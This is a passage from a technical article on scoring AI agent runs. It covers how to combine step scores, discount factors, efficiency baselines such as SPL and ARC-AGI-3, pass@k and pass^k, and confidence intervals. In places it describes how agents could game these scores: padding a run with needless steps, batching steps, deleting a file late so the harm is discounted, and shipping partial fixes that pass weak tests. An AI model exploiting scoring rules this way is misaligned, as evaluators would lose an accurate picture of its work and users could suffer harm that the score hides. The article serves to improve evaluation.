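| Incomplete implementation | 41 | made a partial fix that the tests didn't catch |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | made a short fix and never tested it |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | took an approach that was missing from the reference |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | searched at great length without a clear direction |

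These runs have little in common apart from a low score. The incomplete fixes are false passes, and better tests would turn them into failures. The divergent runs were valid, so calling them lucky makes the usual mistake of reference matching. Without them, the share falls to 9.4%. In the remaining 66 runs, the agent may have produced a good fix in a way that would often fail. Rerunning the agent on the same task would test this, because a lucky pass should be hard to repeat.

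The total also depends on the cutoff, which the researchers took from a pilot study. In that study, it was the cutoff that best separated passing runs from failing ones, but the score was weighted differently and the cutoff may not be the right one for separating skill from luck.

The differences between models are large, however. Only 0.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's passes were lucky, compared with 23.2% of GPT-4.1's. Claude Opus 4.6 had the third-highest pass rate, at 77.3%, but came sixth for the quality of its passing runs. GPT-4o had the lowest pass rate but came third for quality. That does not make it a better choice than Claude Opus 4.6, because it failed about two-thirds of its runs.

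How much a poor process matters depends on the job. A programming agent working on a copy of the code can safely run the tests twenty times, but a shop can't let an agent keep issuing refunds until it gets one right.

### Five ways to combine step scores

Once each step has a score, the evaluator may want a single score for the run. Suppose run A has ten steps that all score 0.9, while run B has nine steps at 1.0 and one at 0.2. With T steps and scores s₁ to s_T, five common operators give:

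| Operator | Formula | Run A | Run B | Better run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T | 9.0 | 9.2 | B |
| Mean | (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) / T | 0.90 | 0.92 | B |
| Product | s₁ · s₂ · … · s_T | 0.35 | 0.20 | A |
| Minimum | the lowest of s₁, …, s_T | 0.9 | 0.2 | A |
| Last step | s_T | 0.9 | 1.0 or 0.2 | depends on where the bad step is |

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean, the minimum and the last step in this way to rank written solutions to exam questions. For agents, the right choice depends on whether they can recover from a mistake. With the same ten scores, B is arguably the better run if its low score is for a mistyped email address that the agent corrected, but nine perfect steps don't make up for sending $40 to a stranger.

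With the sum or the mean, good steps can make up for bad ones, however serious, but with the product, later steps can't make up for a low score. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that all the earlier ones were, the product is the probability that the whole run is free of errors. This suits a proof, where one false step breaks the argument, but it's too harsh on an agent that makes a mistake and fixes it. The product is also misleading if the scores aren't probabilities. A judge might give 0.9 to a step that was correct but a little slow, and ten such steps would give the run a score of 0.35.

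The minimum doesn't allow for recovery either, and it ignores all but the worst step, so a run with one step at 0.2 ties with a run that has six steps at 0.2. Using only the last step assumes that everything important is visible at the end. This is reasonable for a mathematical solution that ends with the answer. In the refund task, the last step is the message to the customer, which may look fine even if the refund never went through.

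### How run length changes the result

The operators also respond differently to longer runs:

| Steps | Sum, if every step scores 0.9 | Product, if every step scores 0.9 | Mean, if one step scores 0.2 and the rest 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 18.0 | 0.12 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 90.0 | 0.00003 | 0.99 |

If step scores are added up, an agent can raise its total by reading the same order ten times, unless the judge scores needless steps zero. Discounting later steps, which the next section covers, limits this gain.

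The product has the opposite problem, because it falls as a run gets longer even if the quality of the steps stays the same. A hard task that needs 20 steps therefore looks worse than an easy one that needs five. An agent can also raise its product by batching two lookups into one step. One remedy is the geometric mean, the T-th root of the product, which gives 0.90 for run A and 0.85 for run B. But in a long enough run, the geometric mean also hides a bad step, as the ordinary mean does. If one step in a run of 100 scores 0.2 and the rest score 1, the geometric mean is still 0.98.

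The ordinary mean of the step scores gives a single fatal step less weight in longer runs. If an agent sends money to a stranger in one step of a 100-step run, and that step scores 0 while the other 99 score 1, the run still scores 0.99.

Each extra step gives the judge another chance to make a mistake, so the minimum score depends on a run's length in practice, though not in principle. If a judge wrongly gives a very low score to 1% of good steps, about 10% of flawless ten-step runs and 63% of flawless 100-step runs will have a low minimum. With judges as unreliable as those that Wan and colleagues tested, the minimum score of a long run may depend more on the judge's mistakes than on the agent's performance.

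### Evidence for choosing an operator

In their mathematics study, Zhang and colleagues compared four operators. For each problem, their scoring model picked the solution with the highest combined score from up to 128 candidates. The figures are the average percentage of problems for which this solution was correct, over all the combinations of models, training methods and problem sets they tried:

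| Operator | Correct solutions chosen |
|---|---|
| Mean | 47.45% |
| Minimum | 47.34% |
| Product | 47.01% |
| Maximum (the best step) | 45.88% |

Scoring a solution by the mean, minimum or product of its step scores worked almost equally well, and only scoring it by its best step was clearly worse. The researchers chose the minimum, arguing that one error invalidates a proof. Their results are weak evidence about agents, because the paper's worked examples have only five steps, while an agent can take hundreds and correct its mistakes along the way.

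The choice of operator made a much larger difference when Bouchard and Chauhan tried to predict whether agents had succeeded. They scored each turn by how confident the model was in its own action, then combined the scores in several ways. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, the mean ranked a successful run above a failed one 73% of the time, but the first turn's score did so only 23% of the time. With another confidence measure, the minimum ranked the successful run higher 72% of the time for GPT-4o mini on retail tasks, but only 24% of the time on telecom tasks. An operator can therefore work well on one set of tasks and usually rank failed runs above successful ones on another. Confidence isn't the same as quality, so these figures don't show which operator suits a judge's scores.

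*ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026) recommends the minimum for safety-critical tasks, where failure at any step should disqualify the run. This is sensible because an agent that leaks a customer's card details shouldn't be able to make up for it by working quickly. But the reported experiments cover only a weighted mean and a geometric mean, so they don't test this recommendation.

They do provide some evidence for a related rule, which sets a minimum score for each quality being judged. Ding's method scores each step from 1 to 5 on several qualities. In one example, a run that gets 5 for searching, 5 for extracting information and 1 for reasoning has an overall score of 3.8, which passes a threshold of 3.5. Requiring a minimum score for each quality would reject it. On web tasks, adding these minimums raised the correlation with human rankings from 0.75 to 0.79. However, they also filtered out more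 than a third of the material, so the two correlations may not cover the same runs.

A language model can also combine the evidence itself. In *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (2026), a model receives notes on the consequences of each step, along with the instruction and the final screen. It lists every condition in the instruction and checks whether the run met it. The run fails if any condition is unmet, but a mistyped search doesn't count against it if the agent corrected the mistake. However, nobody can recalculate the verdict by hand, as they could with a formula.

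If an evaluator wants a formula, it can treat steps that the agent can undo differently from those that it can't:

score = (minimum over irreversible steps) × (mean over the other steps)

Suppose two of the ten steps in each run are irreversible, such as issuing the refund and telling the customer about it. Run A then scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If run B's bad step was a mistyped search, B scores 1.0 × 0.90 = 0.90, which is higher than A. If the bad step was the refund, B scores 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.20, which is far lower than A. The ranking now depends on what went wrong, but someone still has to decide which steps are irreversible, and the formula accounts for the severity of the harm only through the step scores.

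## Discounting for steps, time and cost

Adding up step scores rewards needless steps, and averaging them ignores how long the customer waited. Discounting deals with both problems by giving later steps less weight.

### The discounted return

Let rₜ be the reward that arrives after t steps, and let γ (gamma), the *discount factor*, be a number between 0 and 1. The *discounted return* is:

G = Σ γᵗrₜ = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

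At γ = 0.97, each further step takes 3% off the remaining credit. At γ = 1, G is the ordinary sum.

In an endless run, the weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ). This total is the *effective horizon*, a rough guide to how many steps ahead a reward still matters. It isn't a cutoff, because a reward that far away keeps over a third of its weight. The half-life, the number of steps after which half the weight is left, is often easier to interpret:

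| γ | Effective horizon | Half-life | Weight after 20 steps | After 60 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 14 steps | 36% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 69 steps | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 693 steps | 98% | 94% | 82% |

Because the discount weights have a finite sum, padding a run with extra steps can raise an agent's return only by a limited amount. If every step scores 0.9 and γ = 0.97, the return never exceeds 0.9/0.03 = 30, however long the run.

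Most agent tasks have just one reward, R, at the end, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. All the other terms are then zero, and after T steps the return is:

G = γᵀR

Discounting has become a penalty on length. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of training methods, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) number the steps differently and get γᵀ⁻¹. The different numbering multiplies every agent's score by the same amount, so it can't change a ranking.

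### Reasons to discount

Discounting is mathematically necessary when a process might never end. A program that controls a building's heating could collect rewards forever, and without a discount, a good program and a mediocre one could both have infinite totals. Any γ below 1 prevents this if the rewards are bounded. Agent tests always end, so they don't need discounting for this reason.

Discounting can also make training more stable. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and the training software makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. A reward that arrives 100 steps after an action also depends on everything the agent did in between, so it is a noisy sign of the action's quality. Discounting reduces this noise but also hides some real long-term effects. The γ that works best in training may differ from the one that reflects how much people value a slow success.

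Finally, people may prefer a faster result. Suppose the customer has a 1% chance of leaving at each step. The chance that the customer is still there after T steps is 0.99ᵀ, so the discounted success rate at γ = 0.99 is the share of customers who get their refund.

Only a real preference for speed justifies discounting a published score, and evaluators rarely apply a discount. τ-bench, SWE-bench Verified and the Remote Labor Index all give a success the same credit however many steps it took. The discount factor γ appears mostly in training, and even there Yang and colleagues find that nearly all frameworks for language models set it to 1.

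### How the choice of γ reverses a ranking

Suppose agent X succeeds in 90% of its runs and takes 60 steps each time, while agent Y succeeds in 70% and takes 20. With credit γᵀ for a success and nothing for a failure, their expected scores are:

| γ | X: 0.9 × γ⁶⁰ | Y: 0.7 × γ²⁰ | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.25 | Y |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.57 | Y |
| 0.9937 | 0.62 | 0.62 | tie |
| 0.999 | 0.85 | 0.69 | X |
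| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | X |

X and Y tie when γ⁴⁰ = 0.7/0.9. The winner here depends on whether γ is 0.99 or 0.999, but few people could say which is right for them. It's easier to ask how many steps it takes for a success to lose half its value. X and Y tie at a half-life of about 110 steps, so a team that chooses 100 should narrowly prefer Y, and one that chooses 150 should prefer X.

The formula also works with minutes or dollars in place of steps, but the ranking may change. If each of X's steps takes one second and each of Y's takes five, X finishes in 60 seconds and Y in 100. X is then both faster and more reliable, so it leads at every γ.

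An evaluator should discount each run before averaging. If half of an agent's successes take 20 steps and half take 100, their average credit at γ = 0.99 is 0.59. Discounting the average length of 60 steps would give 0.55.

The formula also does not account for the length of failed runs. An agent that gives up after three steps and one that fails after 300 both score zero, although the second may have cost a hundred times as much.

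Discounting is most misleading when a run can do harm. At γ = 0.99, harm at step 200 keeps 13% of its weight. Suppose an agent completes a job at step 20, worth +1, and deletes a file at step 200, worth −1. The run scores 0 without discounting but 0.818 − 0.134 = 0.684 with it, which looks fairly good. The agent would score even better if it deleted the file later. An evaluator who wants to reward speed can avoid this by discounting only the credit for success and subtracting harm at full weight.

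### What discounting did to trained agents

Discounting in training can make an agent faster, but it can also teach it to stop too soon. In its simplest experiment, *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each guess, the model was told whether the number was higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range each time and never needs more than six guesses. Lowering the discount factor γ shortened the games, bringing the number of guesses closer to what binary search needs. Speed and reliability don't conflict in this game, because the fastest method always finds the number.

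The effect was smaller on web research. *IterResearch* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared training with and without discounted rewards. The discount shortened the average run from 19.1 turns to 18.0 with no apparent loss of accuracy, which averaged 49.1% over six benchmarks with the discount and 48.3% without it.

Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tried four discount factors on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores such as cleaning or heating an object. The discount affected only the training, and the test measured the plain success rate:

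| γ in training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95.6% |
| 0.98 | 96.1% |
| 0.99 | 95.3% |
| 1 | 93.4% |

The best result beat the undiscounted one by about 3 or 4 runs in a test of 128, averaged over three training runs. A mild discount may have helped because ALFWorld fails any run that is unfinished after 50 steps, and an agent that works quickly is less likely to reach that limit. The discount may also just have made training steadier, since Ren and colleagues' method pools evidence from several attempts at a task and γ controls how much distant evidence counts.

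Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, got the opposite result on AppWorld, where agents carry out requests across several simulated apps. A typical request is to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off the others. The training software reran the task's checks after every turn and rewarded the agent for each new check it passed. When the researchers lowered γ from 1 to 0.95, the share of completed tasks fell at all three model sizes:

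- from 71.5% to 68.5% for the model with 4 billion parameters;
- from 78.2% to 68.2% for the one with 9 billion;
- from 78.7% to 65.1% for the one with 35 billion.

Results varied between training runs, so the 3-point drop for the smallest model could be chance, but the other two are harder to dismiss. For the two smaller models, the researchers also reported turns and success by difficulty:

| Model | Tasks | Turns at γ = 1 | Turns at γ = 0.95 | Success at γ = 1 | Success at γ = 0.95 |
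|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| 4 billion | medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| 4 billion | hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| 9 billion | easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| 9 billion | medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| 9 billion | hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

Runs became shorter in every group. The larger model's success rate fell by nearly 7 points on easy tasks and halved on hard ones. Ma and colleagues write that success on easy tasks barely changed, but this is true only of the smaller model. Someone who looked only at the average number of turns would have thought that both models had improved.

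The researchers attribute the losses to what they call a *length tax*. At γ = 0.95, adding a turn reduces the value of all later rewards by 5%, as seen from any earlier turn. The reduction is the same whether the agent idles during the extra turn or reads something essential. When every attempt at a training task succeeded, the shortest attempt earned the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of cases. With the same attempts and γ = 1, this happened in only 5% to 16%. The models therefore learned to use fewer turns on tasks they could already do, and may have done the same on tasks that needed more work.

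Another experiment partly supports this explanation. When the researchers discounted only the groups in which every attempt had succeeded, the 9-billion-parameter model's score still fell from 78.2% to 73.6%, but the smallest model's score didn't fall.

The effective horizon can't fully explain why the studies disagree. At γ = 0.95 it is 20 turns, and the hard AppWorld tasks took more than 30, which fits the losses there. But the same γ did no harm on ALFWorld, where a run can last 50 steps. How useful the extra steps are probably matters more. A number-guessing agent gains nothing from a slower method, but an agent changing alarms may need another turn to notice one it missed.

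### Comparing the agent with a baseline

Discounting charges the same rate for every step, so a long task gets a low score even if the agent wastes nothing. An efficiency score avoids this by comparing the agent's steps with the number the task requires. In 2018, researchers who tested agents' ability to find their way through buildings proposed *success weighted by path length* (SPL). For each run, the score is:

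S · L / max(P, L)

S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, L is the length of the shortest route, and P is the length of the route the agent took. SPL is the average over all runs.

The shortest route for the refund task is six steps, so a successful run of 12 steps gets an SPL score of 0.5. A successful 120-step run of a task that needs 60 also scores 0.5, because SPL depends only on the ratio of the shortest route to the steps taken. With discounting at γ = 0.99, the first agent would lose 6% of its credit for its 6 wasted steps, and the second would lose 45% for its 60. SPL penalizes agent X heavily. If the shortest route is 20 steps, X scores 0.9 × 20/60 = 0.30 and Y scores 0.70.

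A program can calculate the shortest route through a building, but nobody knows the fewest steps in which an agent could repair a large program. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 turn-based puzzle games, uses human players as the baseline instead. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The benchmark's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), names SPL as the inspiration for its scoring. The current formula, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, gives each completed level:

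level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The technical report justifies squaring the ratio of human to agent actions on the grounds that 50% would be too generous for the first agent. Its printed formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a score of 132%, but its text gives the maximum as 115%, as does the documentation.

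The game's score is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on the fourth, and never finishes the fifth:

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 47%

The score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels the agent completed, here 10/15 or 67%. The total score is the average over all games.

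A single score that combines completion and efficiency can be hard to interpret. An agent that finishes all five levels with twice as many actions as a human scores 25%. Another that matches the human action count on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%. The second agent ranks higher, although only the first finishes the game.

Scores depend on the baseline as well as the formula. ARC Prize originally used the second-best human player on each level as its baseline. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one game forced players to make an early choice without enough information, and an unlucky choice ruled out the shortest solution. The baseline is now the median player among those who completed the level, or the slower of the middle two when their number is even. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level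 doesn't spoil the score for an otherwise excellent game. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

The human players received about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved. The payment scheme had no stated bonus for using few actions, so people might be able to play more efficiently than the baseline suggests.

### Limits on steps, time and money

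A hard limit is the crudest discount, since it gives full credit up to the limit and none after it. Agent X scores 90% with a limit of 60 steps but 0% with a limit of 50, where Y wins with 70%. Evaluators need some limit, because an agent can otherwise run up a large bill without making progress, but they should report it with the score.

ARC Prize stops an agent on any level where it has used five times the human number of actions. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, testing a leading model on the whole set can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The limit barely affects the score, because an agent that needed more actions than that would score less than 4% on the level anyway. On a benchmark that gives every success full credit, the same limit could change the results substantially.

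Chen and colleagues raised the turn limit for their web research agent in stages from 2 to 2,048. Accuracy on a sample of 200 difficult questions rose from under 6% to over 40%, with the steepest gains between 16 and 128 turns. Even with a limit of 2,048, the agent used only 80 turns on average. A test with a limit of 16 would have made the agent look incapable of most of this work. Reporting success at several limits lets readers find the figure that applies to their own budget.

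Whether a limit is set in steps, time or money also favours some agents over others. A step limit favours an agent that thinks for a long time before each action, or that batches several tool calls together. Under a time limit, how much an agent can do depends on the speed of the provider's servers. The 90-minute limit on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, which most of the unsuccessful runs reached, would allow more work on faster hardware. A spending limit measures thinking and acting in the same unit, but the amount of work it allows changes whenever the provider changes its prices.

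### Reporting cost beside success

ARC-AGI-3's efficiency score counts only actions that affect the game. An agent can reason for any length of time before each move, or call other tools, without losing credit. It could therefore take as few actions as human players but cost far more than they would.

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* therefore plots each score against the cost per task. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 for a set of 55 games, or about $470 per game. The best score in March, when the benchmark was new, was 0.5%, but those tests used no harness, while the September test let the model keep notes. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the same model scored 99.9% with yet another setup, so the $26,000 applies only to the setup that produced the 62.7%.

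With both figures, a reader can rule out any agent that costs more than another and succeeds less often. The remaining choices depend on what a failure costs. Suppose each step costs 2 cents, so a run costs $1.20 with agent X and $0.40 with agent Y, whether or not it succeeds. When an agent fails, a staff member handles the refund instead. The shop's average cost per refund is then:

| Staff cost per failed run | X | Y | Cheaper agent |
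|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $1.20 + 0.1 × $2 = $1.40 | $0.40 + 0.3 × $2 = $1.00 | Y |
| $4 | $1.60 | $1.60 | tie |
| $5 | $1.70 | $1.90 | X |

The calculation assumes that the shop notices every failure and that no failure does lasting damage. A shop with expensive staff should choose X and one with cheap staff should choose Y, but neither could tell this from a discounted score alone.

Cost per success hides the same information. It is $0.57 for Y and $1.33 for X. An agent that stops after one step and succeeds 10% of the time would beat both, at $0.20, but would leave nine in ten refunds to the staff. If each of those costs $5, the shop would pay an average of $4.52 per refund.

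## Completion rate and repeated runs

The shop's choice between agents X and Y depended on their completion rates, 90% and 70%. Those rates don't show whether an agent fails on the same refunds every time or on different ones. To find out, an evaluator has to run each task several times.

Suppose an agent makes n runs of a task and c of them succeed. The completion rate is the average of c/n over all tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Both equal the completion rate when k = 1.

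Researchers working on code generation defined pass@k because a program that passes good tests is useful no matter how many attempts came before it. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, arguing that customer service requires consistency.

An evaluator can estimate both from the same records by imagining a random choice of k runs out of the n. Let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b items from a. Of the C(n, k) possible choices, C(c, k) contain only successes and C(n−c, k) contain only failures, so for one task:

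pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in three of five runs of the refund task, there are ten possible pairs of runs. Three pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 30%, and nine contain at least one success, so pass@2 is 90%. The benchmark's score on each measure is the average over its tasks.

Squaring the success rate gives (3/5)² = 36%, which is too high on average because it can count one successful run twice. The counting formulas are *unbiased*, meaning their average over many repetitions of the experiment would be correct. They need at least k runs of each task.

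### What the average hides

Two agents could both complete 60% of their runs in different ways. The steady agent always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest, while the variable agent has a 60% chance of solving each task.

| Measure | Steady agent | Variable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | 60% | 60% |
| pass^4 | 60% | 0.6⁴ = 13% |
| pass@4 | 60% | 1 − 0.4⁴ = 97% |

Raising the overall completion rate to the power k gives the right pass^k only for the variable agent. Real agents usually find some tasks much easier than others, and the easy tasks raise pass^k above this estimate. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o completed about 61% of its runs. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or 2%. The measured value was just under 25%.

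Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and therefore passes three runs in a row 42% of the time. This calculation holds for a single task or a set of equally hard ones. Anthropic writes that by k = 10, pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k falls to 0%. But the steady agent, which always passes the same 60% of tasks, would score 60% on both at every k. As k grows, pass^k falls towards the share of tasks the agent never fails, and pass@k rises towards the share it can solve at all.

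Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from ability. If p is the agent's success rate on a task, its consistency score is (2p − 1)², which is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The steady agent scores 1 and the variable agent 0.04. Because an agent that always fails also scores 1, the score means little without the completion rate. Agents also look more consistent than they are when the number of runs is small. With five runs per task, the variable agent's expected score is 0.23 instead of 0.04.

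### Twenty runs of 507 tasks

Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each of ThinkingBox's 507 business tasks, which comes to 10,140 runs per model. Five of the models show how far the measures can diverge:

| Model | Completion rate | pass^20 | pass@20 | Tasks always passed | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 91.1% | 128 | 45 |
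| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 71.0% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 93.9% | 68 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 89.4% | 38 | 54 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are about a point apart on completion rate, but Claude Opus 5 had nearly twice as many tasks that it passed in all 20 runs and more than twice as many that it failed in all 20. GPT-6 Astra comes fifth of the 18 on completion rate and second on pass^20, while Kimi-K3 comes sixth on completion rate and first on pass@20.

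Li and colleagues say they computed the pass^20 column with the shortcut (c/n)^k, so a task passed in 19 of 20 runs contributes 36% instead of nothing. They chose it because the unbiased formula gives zero to every task with fewer than k successes, and so barely distinguishes models on hard tasks. The shortcut inflates scores somewhat. The exact share of tasks passed in all 20 runs is 7.5% for Qwen3.8-27B (38 of 507) and 25.2% for GPT-5.4. For Claude Opus 5, the published figure equals the exact share. The shortcut can also change the ranking of models. Kimi-K3 leads Claude Opus 4.6 on the published pass^20, by 17.6% to 15.5%, although Claude Opus 4.6 passed 70 tasks every time and Kimi-K3 only 68.

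A long streak can also end for reasons unrelated to the agent. Li and colleagues count system errors as failures. If such errors ruined 1% of runs, even a flawless agent would pass all 20 runs on only 82% of tasks. The simulated customer can also cause failures. In an audit of 15,000 conversations, two language models flagged at least one unsupported or contradictory statement by the customer in 895. People confirmed only about half of the flagged statements they checked, and not every such statement ruins a run, but even rare mistakes add up over 20 runs. Grading errors have the same effect at large k.

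### Work that allows retries and work that doesn't

Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that must be consistent. One success is enough when it is easy to recognise and the failures do no harm, as with a programming agent that has good tests. With up to four attempts, the variable agent would solve 97% of its tasks, using an average of 1.6 runs per task. The steady agent would solve 60% and average 2.2 runs, because it would use all four attempts on every task it can't do.

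Without a reliable way to check results, pass@k overstates how often a user gets a correct one. If the variable agent writes four replies to a customer and nobody can tell which are correct, choosing one at random succeeds only 60% of the time.

Unattended refunds don't allow retries, so pass^k is the better guide. But it describes k repeats of the same task, not tasks from k different customers. If four customers bring tasks drawn at random, either agent has a 0.6⁴, or 13%, chance of completing all four. The shop can use the completion rate alone to work out how many failures to expect.

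At large k, pass^k also measures the share of task types that the shop could hand over completely. If real requests resemble the test tasks, that share is 60% with the steady agent and zero with the variable one.

### Error bars for repeated runs

Suppose the steady and variable agents each make five runs of 100 tasks. The *standard error* is the typical size of the error due to chance, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way. Treating the 500 runs as independent gives √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points, for both agents. For the steady agent, this is wrong:

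| What the score should describe | Steady agent | Variable agent |
|---|---|---|
| These 100 tasks | 0 points | 2.2 points |
| New tasks of the same kind | 4.9 points | 2.2 points |

Rerunning the steady agent on the same tasks would give exactly 60% again. But its five runs of a task always have the same outcome, so the evaluator learns no more about new tasks from all five than from one, and has only 100 independent results.

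In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends averaging the runs of each task and then calculating the standard error from the task averages, which statisticians call clustering by task. When several tasks share a source, such as questions about one passage of text, the whole group should form one cluster. Miller found that grouping questions this way tripled the standard error on one reading test.

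Li and colleagues resampled whole tasks and got an interval of 62.8% to 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. Pooling all 10,140 runs would have given about 65.6% to 67.4%, which is about a quarter as wide and too narrow for a claim about new tasks.

The error is common enough to affect leaderboards. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. Confidence intervals from the pooled runs were about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same 99. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models on the leaderboard were too close to rank.

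Those models wrote one answer per run and used no tools, but at least one coding agent behaved similarly. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), the agent attempted each of 128 tasks eight times. It never solved 83 of the tasks, solved 10 every time, and had mixed results on only 35.

Chance can still hide small improvements on a fixed set of tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested each of 12 combinations of model, harness and settings ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each combination's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6 points. With typical variation, an evaluator would need about nine runs per task from each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point improvement, and 36 runs for a 1-point improvement.

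A model's *temperature* controls how randomly it picks words, and setting it to zero didn't remove the variation. In one example, two runs at temperature zero produced identical text for 93 tokens. Then one searched a single file and the other a whole directory, and only the run that searched the directory solved the task. The setting also lowered one model's completion rate in one harness from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller advises against changing the temperature merely to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour being measured.

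Comparing two agents task by task is a better way to reduce noise. If both agents find the same tasks hard, much of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out. With standard errors SE_A and SE_B, and a correlation r between the agents' task scores:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

If both standard errors are 4 points, the difference has a standard error of 5.7 points when r = 0 and 4 points when r = 0.5.

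*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses the McNemar test to compare which tasks an agent solves in every run before and after a change. The test counts the tasks that gain or lose this consistency and ignores the rest. If 15 tasks gain it and 5 lose it, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on the usual error-bar formulas with fewer than a few hundred data points. For example, an agent that passes all 20 tasks in a test gets a standard error of zero, although its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 83%. Error bars from one setup also don't cover differences between setups, such as the 6-point gap Anthropic measured when it changed the computing resources.

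### More tasks or more runs

The best way to divide a budget depends on how much of the variation comes from the tasks. Let B be the variance of the agent's success rate from task to task, and W the average variance between runs of the same task. With N tasks and R runs of each:

variance of the score = (B + W/R) / N

More runs shrink only W/R, while more tasks shrink everything. Miller gives an example in which success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so that B = 1/12 and W = 1/6. With those values, a budget of 500 runs gives:

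| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error for new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 2.2 points |
| 250 | 2 | 2.6 points |
| 100 | 5 | 3.4 points |
| 25 | 20 | 6.1 points |

If enough tasks exist, running each task once is the best way to estimate the completion rate alone. But one run per task can't distinguish the steady agent from the variable one, and estimating pass^5 takes at least five runs per task. If the number of tasks is fixed, repeating runs also improves precision, up to a limit. In Miller's example, running every task twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, running it four times cuts the variance by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

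Writing and checking a good task often costs far more than running it. Zhou and colleagues give the most economical number of runs as:

R* = √((W / B) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run))

If a task costs $50 to create and $1 to run, Miller's values give an optimum of 10 runs per task. In Zhou and colleagues' data, W was only about 0.28 times B, which would lower the optimum to about four. They suggest a pilot with two or three runs per task to estimate W and B before spending the rest of the budget.

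Evaluators don't have to run every task the same number of times. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, start from a plan of 880 coding tasks with five runs each. They make only 1,100 of the 4,400 planned runs, one for every task and a second for 220 tasks chosen at random. If the paired runs rarely disagree, the missing runs probably wouldn't have changed the score much, so the interval around the estimated score can be narrower. In a replay of recorded results, this gave narrower intervals than sampling 1,100 runs at random for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction in width of 30.6%. The interval is for the score that the full plan would have produced, not for performance on new tasks.

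Cheng and colleagues choose the repeats before seeing any results. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) instead argues for letting early results guide later runs, because it aims to find the most damaging failures in few runs. That suits fault-finding but can distort a completion rate. If an evaluator reruns only the failures, once each, and counts any success, the variable agent's score rises from 60% to 84%, which is its pass@2 rather than its completion rate.

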